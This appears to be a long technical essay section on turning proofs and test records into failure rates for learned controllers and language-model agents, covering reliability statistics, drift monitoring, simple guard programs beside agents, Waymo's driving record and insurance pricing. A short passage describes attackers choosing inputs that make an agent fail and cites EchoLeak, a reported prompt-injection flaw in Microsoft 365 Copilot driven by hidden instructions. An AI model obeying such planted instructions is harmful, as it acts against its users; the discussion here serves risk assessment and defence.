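When an update changes the controller, the old proof gives no bound for the new network, even if only a few parameters changed, so the developer has to repeat the verification. For a language-model agent, a new prompt, tool or permission can also make the old proof inapplicable. An update can also shift the operational profile, because a learned controller partly determines which states it encounters, as Marzari and colleagues point out.

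Test results also lose some of their relevance when a new version replaces the one tested, so the time between releases limits how much direct evidence each version can accumulate. Suppose a developer replaces an agent every 60 days and runs ten copies of each version continuously, for a total of 14,400 hours per version. If no copy fails, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0002 per hour, or 1.8 failures per copy per year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the developer would need to run about 2,100 copies for the 60 days without a failure.

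Evidence from earlier versions could help. Under the IEC 61508 standard, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They argue that this is too strict because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. But bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, and it is hard to decide how much weight to give the older evidence.

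### Arguing that a new version is no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much an assessor can infer from an older system. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails on a fraction pₐ of demands, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as good as the old one if the assessor is right, and fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong. Its expected probability of failure on demand is then

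c · pₐ + (1 − c)

With pₐ = 0.001 and c = 90%, this is about 0.10, a hundred times the old system's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt (1 − c).

A few tests remove most of this pessimism, since a system that fails on every demand would fail the first test. The next table shows the worst case when the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's figure is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse:

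| Tests without a failure | Worst-case expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

More tests alone cannot bring the result below 0.001, because a system that is "no worse" than the old one may be only equally good. The result can fall further if the assessor believes the old system might have no faults. If the assessor gives that a 50% probability, the result drops to 0.000037 after 10,000 tests.

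Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use the probability distribution for an old system's failure probability as the starting point for a new one, even when the new system is certainly no worse. An improvement might turn a very bad system, which tests would expose, into a moderately bad one that can pass them. In one of their examples, reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 in 100,000 after 100,000 tests without a failure, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000.

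The same reasoning applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose maker wants 95% confidence that it has at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. The maker starts with 90% confidence that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter. Without evidence from elsewhere, the car needs to drive about 76 million miles without a fatality.

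If the car has already driven safely in another city where conditions are probably no easier, the maker may need fewer miles in the new city, or even none. But a much longer record in the first city eventually raises the requirement again. Such a record makes it likely that the car is almost perfectly safe there, and under the maker's assumptions, the new city could be more dangerous in exactly that case.

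### Attackers who choose the starting state

An attacker can change the operational profile. Suppose agent A receives 10,000 kinds of message, always fails on five of them and never fails on the others. Agent B fails on every kind with probability 0.001. If all kinds are equally common, A is safer, because it fails on 0.05% of messages and B fails on 0.1%. But an attacker who discovers one of the five dangerous messages can make A fail every time by sending it, and cannot raise B's failure probability above 0.001.

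A bound on the average over starting states therefore fails under attack, but a worst-case bound over the same states still holds. For A, however, the worst-case bound was already 1, so it doesn't limit the failure rate. A's failure rate might be low for months and then jump on the day someone finds a dangerous message.

Language-model agents are exposed to this because they read many emails and web pages written by outsiders. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a reported vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit through hidden instructions without the user clicking anything.

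Even when the worst-case bound is low, an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of causing a failure, 1,000 attempts cause one failure on average. Attackers may also find inputs outside the verified start set, or interfere during a window. In Katz and colleagues' collision avoidance model, the other aircraft moves at random, but a hostile pilot could steer towards a collision. To cover that case, an analyst would have to assume that the other aircraft chooses the most dangerous movement at every step.

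### Reliability-growth models

Developers also make systems safer by fixing the faults that they find. Reliability-growth models try to predict how quickly this happens. The best-known, the power law, grew out of a 1964 study of aircraft accessories, in which cumulative failures plotted against test time on logarithmic scales lay close to a straight line. NIST's *NHPP power law* gives the expected number of failures by time t as

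M(t) = a · tᵇ

and the failure rate as its derivative, a · b · tᵇ⁻¹. The rate falls if b is below 1. At any time, it equals b times the average rate so far. With b = 0.5, a system expected to fail ten times in its first 100 hours averages 0.1 failures per hour over that period, but its rate at the end is only 0.05.

Extrapolating such a curve is risky. The National Research Council notes that the power law assumes continuous improvement, even when nobody is changing the design. The model also ignores changes in test conditions. If engineers fix the faults they find at low temperatures and then test at high temperatures, the system may appear to get worse. The Council opposes forecasting with growth models that haven't been comprehensively validated, and expects validation to show regularly that they can't predict beyond the very near future.

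The record for software is no more encouraging. Shape of Code finds too little reliability data to conclude that any of the many proposed models consistently predicts better than the others. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how often developers find defects, because there was not enough confidence in the available methods.

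Another model described by the National Research Council treats each fault separately, so the failure rate drops in steps as developers fix faults. This model seems better suited to an agent that changes only at updates. But its forecasts depend on estimates of how well each fix works, and they are too optimistic if they ignore faults that testing has not yet revealed.

### Detecting that a rate no longer holds

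Operators can instead monitor failures for signs that the rate has changed. A common mistake is to repeat a test designed for a single use. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if an operator repeats it indefinitely. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a test with a nominal error rate of 5% after every observation in streams of language-model evaluations without drift. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

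Timans and colleagues use a test that remains valid however often the operator checks it. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the failure rate is above a limit ε. After each task, the test multiplies the wealth by

1 + s(z − ε)

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and s is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the result. If the failure probability never exceeds ε, the expected wealth never rises. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) presents as the basis for this kind of monitoring, then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The proof follows the same steps as the one for barrier certificates, with the gambler's wealth in place of the danger score.

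Suppose the limit is one failure per 1,000 tasks, and an update raises the true rate to three. If the operator sets the bet for an increase of this size, each failure triples the wealth and each success reduces it by 0.2%. With δ = 1%, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100. After the update, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.003 · ln 3 + 0.997 · ln(0.997/0.999) ≈ 0.0013 per task

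Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the alarm takes about 3,500 tasks to go off. The true average is slightly higher because the last failure usually overshoots a wealth of 100, but it is still below 4,000. At 500 tasks a day, the operator would learn of the change in a little over a week, after 11 or 12 failures.

This calculation assumes that monitoring begins at the update. If the monitor had already run for 10,000 tasks at the old rate, the gambler would have lost most of the original wealth, and the delay would be about three times as long. Timans and colleagues derive a similar effect and suggest using only recent observations, which shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely. The operator could also restart the test at every known update. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so with δ = 1% and six updates a year, the total chance of a false alarm from these tests would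 be up to 6%.

The number of failures needed for an alarm depends mainly on the size of the increase, even if failures are very rare. If harmful incidents rise from one to three per million hours, the alarm still requires 11 or 12 incidents, which would take almost 4 million hours. Operators may therefore have to monitor warning signs that occur more often, such as payments that a safeguard blocked. But the relationship between those signs and serious incidents can change. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the rate is still below the limit, because δ limits only false alarms.

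A developer can compare an update directly with the old version in a canary test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version before it is released to everyone. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides a sequential test for this comparison. If the two versions get equal traffic and are equally reliable, the next failure is equally likely to come from either, even if total traffic varies during the day. If the new version instead fails three times as often, it causes three-quarters of the failures. Detecting this with δ = 1% would take at least about 35 failures across both versions. That is about three times as many as in the earlier example, but the developer does not need to know the old version's failure rate in advance.

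## How much confidence a converted rate can carry

Monitoring can show that a failure rate was wrong only after the agent has started to fail, but an insurer or regulator has to decide how far to trust the rate before then. A proof can settle only part of that decision, because it bounds failures in a model that may not match the deployed agent.

### Doubt about the model

An analyst can include this doubt in the rate itself:

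expected rate = P(model adequate) × proved rate + P(model inadequate) × rate in that case

A model is adequate here if the real agent fails no more often than the proof allows. Suppose the proved rate is one failure per billion hours and the analyst has 1% doubt about the model. Suppose also that if the model is wrong, the agent fails once per 10,000 hours. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

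or one failure per million hours, which is a thousand times the proved rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A stronger proof, of one failure per trillion hours, would hardly change the result, but reducing the doubt to 0.1% would lower it almost tenfold.

A fleet of 1,000 copies of the agent running all year has about nine expected failures, but an insurer is unlikely to see a year with about nine, because every copy depends on the same model. There is a 99% chance that the model is adequate, in which case the fleet will almost certainly have no failures, and a 1% chance that the fleet will have nearly 900.

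### Where a model can be wrong

For a learned controller, the model includes the dynamics, which may themselves be learned, as in Mazouz and colleagues' work. The model also describes faults, so Bacci and Parker's bounds do not cover a motor that sticks more often than they assumed.

Sensors are another source of error. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to an Airbus A330's poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in sensor data. A proof that assumed clean readings would not have covered this accident.

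The definition of failure may leave out some harms. Katz and colleagues count only near mid-air collisions, so a passenger injury during a violent climb would not be a failure in their model.

The deployed code can also differ from what the analyst verified, or depend on something nobody listed. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

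The verification tool may contain errors, but specialists worry about this less than newcomers do. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) draws on personal experience to rank the threats to a proof. Mistakes in the formal statements come first, because a proof can be sound and still not mean what its readers think. Researchers who ran automated checks on a number of specifications in the formal language Z, some from industry, found flaws in most. Gaps in the analysis come next, such as the step from a verified design to the code that runs. Errors in the tool come last, and Rushby knew of no false result from a major tool that had gone on to wider use. Some tools also keep the part that must be correct very small. The core of the theorem prover HOL Light has about 400 lines, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved the core sound.

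Rushby leaves misunderstood requirements out of this ranking because they are not specific to formal proof, but considers them the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

Rushby believes that, with enough checking, an assessor could justify a probability of about 10⁻⁴ that the formal statements are wrong, a similar figure for gaps, and 10⁻⁵ for errors in the tool. In the example above, the total of about 2 in 10,000 gives an expected rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still 22 times the proved rate. These figures are judgements about small, simple programs. A model that has to represent weather, users or other pilots will leave more doubt.

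Verifying a range of models instead of one gives a weaker bound but leaves less doubt about whether it holds. The balancing robot falls from a wobble with probability 0.1 per step, which gives one fall in 810 steps. If the true probability could be as high as 0.2, with recovery correspondingly less likely, the bound has to allow one fall in 405 steps. This doubles the proved failure rate, but the analyst only needs to know that the probability is at most 0.2, not its exact value.

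### Software that may be perfect

Certification of aircraft software has a similar gap between evidence and rates. The DO-178B guidelines list 65 assurance objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The corresponding limits for the whole system are around 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Rushby asks how one more objective, a stricter standard for test coverage, could make software a hundred times more reliable.

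The answer Rushby adopts comes from Littlewood. Careful development and proof do not measure a failure rate, but they can support the belief that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so the assessor gives it a probability. Since perfect software cannot fail,

P(fails on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(fails on a demand, if imperfect)

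This is the model-doubt formula with the proved rate set to zero. An assessor who knows nothing about how often imperfect software would fail can assume that it always fails. The probability of imperfection is then an upper bound on the probability of failure on demand.

The idea is most useful for long periods of operation. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that if software has no faults with probability P, its chance of surviving any number of demands is at least P. A small failure probability gives no such floor, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls towards zero as the number of demands n grows. In their example, a system will face 10,000 independent demands, and its owner wants to be 90% sure that none will end in an accident. The owner could show that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per demand, or that the software has a 90%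 probability of being free of faults. For longer lives, the two claims are no longer equivalent:

| Demands | Chance of no failure if p is 10⁻⁵ per demand | Chance of no failure if the software is fault-free with probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | At least 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% | At least 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | At least 90% |

The floor also does not depend on the operational profile, as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses stay the same.

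Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that regulators or the public would accept the floor alone. Most people would reject aircraft software that had a 10% chance of containing faults and, if faulty, failed on 1% of flights. They therefore want evidence that even faulty software would rarely fail. That evidence can be far weaker than a demonstration of 10⁻⁹, because it matters mainly early in the product's life, before operating experience has accumulated.

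Justifying a value for the probability of perfection is harder. A developer might argue that earlier products of the same process were fault-free, but we can know only that they ran for a long time without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest allowing for this by treating such products as having a failure probability close to zero. The theory also needs testing, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes validating it experimentally. The paper notes that counting faults or failures cannot show whether a standard for safety-critical software works, because nobody expects to find any.

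Few learned controllers can be considered perfect, because under many models, including the balancing robot's, eventual failure is certain. If a proof bounds the failure rate by a positive constant λ, the probability of surviving to time t is at least P(model adequate) × exp(−λt), which falls over time. With 99% confidence in the model and a proved bound of one failure per billion hours, this lower limit is still 98% after ten million hours.

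### A simple guard beside a complex agent

Perfection is more plausible for a small program that monitors a complex one. Suppose a language-model agent makes payments, and a short program blocks every payment to an account not on an approved list. A payment to an unapproved account goes through only if the agent attempts it and the program fails to block it.

Littlewood and Rushby analyse systems of this type. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. They prove that

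P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(main system fails on a demand) × P(guard is imperfect)

The probability that the main system fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that the guard has a fault. The guard either has a fault or does not, whichever demand arrives, so the difficulty of a demand cannot link the two events. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs would be wrong because, as Knight and Leveson found, both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that a faulty guard fails every time the main system does, which makes their product an upper bound on the probability that both fail.

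Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to guards that are only "quasi-perfect". Dependence can remain in either case, because one misunderstanding could make an assessor too optimistic about both the agent and the guard. If the approved list contains a fraudulent account, for example, the agent and the guard may both accept it. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both:

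P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P(main system fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

With values that Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible and conservative, this is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵. An agent that made 1,000 payments a year would then send at most 0.02 wrong payments a year on average. Reducing the 10⁻³ and 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵. They think a smaller C may be difficult to justify, in which case C limits the reliability that anyone can claim.

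Another approach is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that the agent's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that the guard's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The two beliefs need not be independent. The approach doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be in the remaining 15% of doubt, so it does not give an expected rate.

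A guard can also block correct payments. Littlewood and Rushby count these errors separately because they can happen even when the agent has made no mistake.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Operating experience is evidence about the real agent, whatever the model left out. Under a constant failure rate λ, the probability of no failure in T hours, exp(−λT), is 5% when

T = −ln 0.05 / λ ≈ 3/λ

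After T hours without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a rate below one per billion hours at that confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one agent or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 copies. For 99% confidence, it takes 4.6 billion hours. If the agent fails once during the test, even 95% confidence requires 4.7 billion hours.

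Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993 by calculating how long a tester would wait for the first failure. In their example, a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, so ten test systems would run for about 114,000 years before one was likely to fail. Rushby cites their paper and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, for the view that random testing can measure software failure probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁴.

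Fixing faults during the test doesn't make the test short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure probabilities fell as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue to the required level. Under that assumption, finding the last bug that needed to be removed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Even these figures depend on three conditions, which Ladkin thinks assessors must verify strictly. Future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the record, the chance of failure must not depend on the program's history, and somebody must notice every failure. Ladkin gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that one combination of inputs switches on and that never appears in the operating record. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software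 will fail, although the customer's inputs match the record in every other way. For language-model agents, noticing every failure is probably the harder condition to verify, since a wrong answer may look like a right one. The correlation between tests, described earlier, can also make a long record much weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests.

### The driverless-car record

Even a large operating record can be too short to show that a failure rate is low enough. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Salako and colleagues required a self-driving car to have at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's record is therefore slightly too short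 even if no crash was fatal, and its announcement gives no separate figure for deaths. Measuring a rate of one death per 100 million miles to within 20% would take nearly 100 deaths, or about 10 billion miles.

The record is much more informative about less serious crashes. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 1,030 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. A count of 185 has a margin of error from chance of about 14%.

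Crashes with serious or fatal injuries are far rarer. In data up to March 2026, covering about 220 million miles, Waymo reported 47 fewer of them than the human benchmark, a 94% reduction. That implies about 50 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the human benchmark is exact, the real reduction could be anywhere from 82% to 99%.

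These are the company's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% and 82% reductions are directly comparable only if both studies count the same types of crash. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Hughes, 2026) notes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

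The cars in this record drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). In the summer of 2026, Waymo was preparing for driverless service in four more cities, testing a new car model and planning driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. Ladkin's condition about inputs cannot be assumed to hold after any of these changes without further argument, so the existing miles are weaker evidence of the failure rate under the new conditions.

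### Faster ways to find rare failures

Some programs can be tested on a lifetime's worth of demands in an afternoon. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated system that ran and checked 320 tests per second on each processor core. Showing a failure probability below one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests, which a computer with 32 such cores would finish in under eight minutes. If the software takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, the same computer could test all 134 million possible inputs in less than a day.

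Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing works for systems that act rarely. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets their ten-hour requirement, while a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Ashmore agrees that real-time software is a difficult case.

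Language-model agents lie between these cases. If a task takes ten minutes, 3 million tasks would take 57 years on one copy but three weeks on 1,000 copies. If none of the tasks failed, this would be enough to show a failure probability below one in a million per task with 95% confidence. Developers would need to find 3 million realistic tasks and check all the results.

For aircraft, simulation offers the same speed. By an earlier calculation, the collision avoidance system can have at most 6 near misses in 10 million encounters if it is to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. Five million simulated encounters without a near miss would support a rate within that limit with 95% confidence. But the simulated aircraft come from an encounter model, so the result depends on that model just as a proof does. More simulation reduces the statistical error but not the doubt about the model.

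Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur. Each simulated run i has a weight wᵢ, which is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The estimate from N runs is

failure probability ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. Suppose a car crashes only when heavy rain coincides with a broken camera. This happens on one trip in a million, and the car then crashes with probability 0.1. Ordinary simulation would produce one crash per 10 million trips. If the tester simulates only trips with rain and a broken camera, every run has a weight of one in a million. A thousand runs then produce about 100 crashes and an estimate of one in 10 million, with a standard error of about 10%.

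The method works only if the tester knows which conditions are dangerous. If the car also crashed on one dry trip in a million, the tester could not learn this from the thousand rainy trips, and the true crash rate would be eleven times the estimate. The weights also depend on the assumed frequency of rain and broken cameras.

Near misses and other precursors happen more often than accidents, so they offer evidence from real operation. An analyst can estimate the number of accidents by multiplying the number of precursors by the share that end in an accident, as MITRE did for the TCAS reversal failures. This share may be hard to measure directly. If one precursor in 10,000 ends in an accident, an analyst would have to observe tens of thousands of them.

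Borrowing the share from another system is risky, as Waymo's figures show. If the same share of injury crashes were serious for Waymo as for human drivers, an 82% reduction in injury crashes would imply an 82% reduction in serious ones. Waymo reports 95%, so using the human share would overestimate its serious crashes by a factor of 3.6. Chance may explain some of the difference, since there were few serious crashes. The borrowed share overestimates the risk for Waymo, but it could underestimate the risk for a software agent whose safeguards catch small mistakes and miss large ones.

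### Combining a proof with experience

Proof and operating experience together justify more confidence than either does alone. If an assessor has no proof and starts out considering every constant failure rate equally plausible, then after a year without a failure, the probability of another such year is only 50%. More generally, the probability of surviving a further time s after surviving time t without a failure is t/(t + s).

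Strigini and Povyakalo start instead with a probability P that the software has no faults. The assessor doesn't have to say how likely each failure probability is if there are faults. They prove that the worst case is a single value q, which gives

P(no failure in s more demands) = (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(t+s)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^t)

where t is now the number of demands already survived. They then use the value of q that makes the result lowest. The most dangerous software is not the worst case, because it would have failed already. Software that hardly ever fails is not the worst case either, because it will probably survive the future demands too. The lowest result comes from a failure probability in between, small enough to have escaped notice so far and large enough to matter later.

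In one of their examples, a safety-critical system in a car model has a 50% probability of being fault-free, and the whole fleet has run for a year without a failure. The probability of another year without a failure is then above 80%, even in the worst case. When past and future operation are equally long and consist of many demands, the formula simplifies to 2√P / (1 + √P), which gives 83% for P = 50%. The next table shows the worst case for other periods:

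| Future operation compared with past | Worst case if P is 50% | Worst case if P is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 97% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 83% | 97% |
| Ten times as long | 60% | 93% |
| Without limit | 50% | 90% |

The same reasoning applies to the agent with a proved rate of one failure per billion hours and 1% doubt about the model. If the analyst knew that a wrong model meant one failure per 10,000 hours, about 69,000 hours without a failure would reduce the doubt's contribution to the expected rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the analyst does not know that rate, and a lower one would be harder to detect. In the worst case, the contribution after T hours without a failure is about 0.0037/T per hour. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ takes 3.7 million hours, or 420 copies running for a year, and the expected rate is then at most two failures per billion hours. Without a proof, the rule of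 three required 3 billion hours for a similar claim.

Most of this reduction comes from the analyst's initial 99% confidence in the model, so an assessor who starts with less confidence needs a longer record. The result also assumes that no failure occurs. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure in final testing invalidates a claim of perfection, and that developers must then replace the whole guard. The agent's proof allows for some failures, but an early one would be strong evidence against the model. In the original example, where the failure rate is one per 10,000 hours if the model is wrong, a failure in the first few hours would raise the analyst's doubt from 1% to 99.9%.

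## Using a converted rate in insurance and forecasting

An insurer uses a failure rate to set a price, and a forecaster uses it to estimate the probability of an event by a given date. Both have to allow for doubt about the model, though in different ways, and neither can directly use the upper bound from a proof.

### From a failure rate to a premium

An insurer starts from the expected loss:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × severity

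Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is their average cost. If a customer's agent makes 200,000 payments a year, one payment in 100,000 goes wrong, and the average mistake costs $5,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The premium must also cover expenses, profit and the capital the insurer holds for bad years.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a pricing formula for AI agents. Their report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, and has co-authors at insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. The formula is

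premium = (expected loss × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the customer's industry. The accumulation factor adjusts for the chance that one cause leads to claims from many customers at once. With invented factors of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3 and a profit margin of 10%, the expected loss of $10,000 gives a premium of $15,600.

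Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, charge separately for bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅

Suppose an insurer sets the annual premium at (1 + θ) times the expected loss plus λ times CVaR₉₅, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, with θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. One customer has a 1% chance of a single $1 million loss each year, and another has about 100 independent losses a year of $100 each. Both have an expected annual loss of $10,000. In the worst 5% of years, the first customer loses $200,000 on average and the second about $12,000, so their premiums are $22,000 and about $12,600. The second customer's agent fails 10,000 times as often but costs less to insure.

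The policy's terms also matter, because the insurer pays only the part of a loss above the deductible, up to a limit. Suppose 90% of an agent's failures cost $1,000, 9% cost $50,000 and 1% cost $2 million. With a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $1 million, only one failure in ten leads to a claim, and the insurer pays an average of $13,600 per failure. About three-quarters of that comes from the $2 million failures. If a proof doesn't distinguish between failures by cost, every failure could still be a $2 million one, and the insurer would then pay about 74 times as much per failure.

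Insurers also have to limit accumulation. Suppose each customer costs an insurer $1,000 in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in a shared model costs it $100,000 per customer. The average cost per policy has an expected value of $1,990. By a formula from Xu and colleagues, its standard deviation stays near $9,850 however many policies the insurer sells, for the same reason that a shared fault dominated the fleet of 10,000 agents. To survive a failure that hit every user of one model, an insurer that can afford to lose $50 million could sell those users only 50 policies with $1 million limits. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of these suppliers for now, which leaves customers uninsured against a major cause of joint failures.

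### Why an upper bound is not a price

The earlier bound of 88 expected failures in a year of continuous operation puts the expected loss at no more than $88,000 if each failure costs $1,000. If the bound is 35 times too high, as the worst-start bound was for the balancing robot, the true expected loss is about $2,500. A competitor with good test data could charge $4,000 and still make a profit. An insurer that charged $88,000 would attract only customers who expected their own agents to fail nearly that often, a problem insurers call adverse selection.

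A premium based on a best estimate has to account for doubt about the model. Take the earlier agent with a proved rate of one failure per billion hours, and suppose a failure costs $1 million. For a year of continuous operation, the proved rate gives an expected loss of about $9. Accounting for the 1% doubt about the model raises the expected loss to about $8,800.

An upper bound is more useful to a regulator who only has to decide whether a risk is below a threshold. If the bound is below the threshold, so is the true rate, provided the model is adequate. A loose bound may lead the regulator to reject a safe agent, but it won't lead the regulator to approve a dangerous one. A loose bound can be useless to a forecaster, though, because an upper bound of 88 expected failures a year is compatible with any probability of at least one failure from zero to almost 100%.

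### Adjusting a rate as claims arrive

Once an insurer has some claims data, it can combine them with its prior estimate by credibility weighting:

revised rate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate, where Z = T / (T + K)

T is the exposure observed so far, and K is the exposure at which the observed and prior rates have equal weight. Suppose the prior rate is 0.02 claims per agent-year and K is 100 agent-years:

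| Experience | Observed rate | Z | Revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agent-years, no claims | 0 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| 50 agent-years, 3 claims | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 500 agent-years, 30 claims | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.053 |

K equals the prior rate divided by the variance of the insurer's prior distribution for that rate. Here, K = 100 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.014 claims per agent-year. If the standard deviation were twice as large, K would be 25, and three claims in 50 agent-years would raise the estimate to 0.047.

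A converted rate could serve as the prior, but a proof does not supply K, so someone has to judge how far the real rate might be from the proved one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for combining expert judgement with limited data. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely publicised failure.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

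Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent causes 0.01 serious events a year on average, and a 10% chance that it causes one. The mean rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 events a year

It is tempting to put this mean into the formula for the probability of at least one event, which gives 1 − exp(−0.109), or 10.3%. The correct method is to calculate the probability for each possible rate and then average:

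0.9 × (1 − exp(−0.01)) + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−1)) = 7.2%

If the rate is one event a year, the mean overstates the probability of at least one event in a year because some years have several. A year with three events counts three times towards the mean but only once towards that probability.

The same uncertainty makes many events more likely:

| | Rate known to be 0.109 | Rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
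| Expected events in a year | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Exactly one event in a year | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| At least one event in a year | 10.3% | 7.2% |
| At least three events in a year | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| At least one event in ten years | 66% | 19% |

Three events in one year would be very unlikely if the rate were known to be 0.109. If the rate is uncertain, there is a 10% chance that the agent has a much higher failure rate, and three events in a year would not be unusual for such an agent.

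For a policy that pays $1 million for every event, the mean gives the correct expected loss of $109,000. For a policy that pays only for the first event each year, it gives $103,000 instead of the correct $72,000. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, would charge about one-fiftieth of the correct amount if it used the mean to price cover for only the third and later events in a year.

Credibility weighting also works badly here because the rate has two widely separated possible values. After one event in one year, the credibility formula revises the rate to 0.51, but the exact calculation gives 0.81 because that event makes it 80% likely that the agent has the higher rate. Doubt about the model behind a proof creates the same kind of uncertainty about the rate.

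### How insurers price agents

In 2026, most policies that might cover an agent's mistakes did not price that risk. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports a finding by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it. Rosanes also notes a criticism that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist cover.

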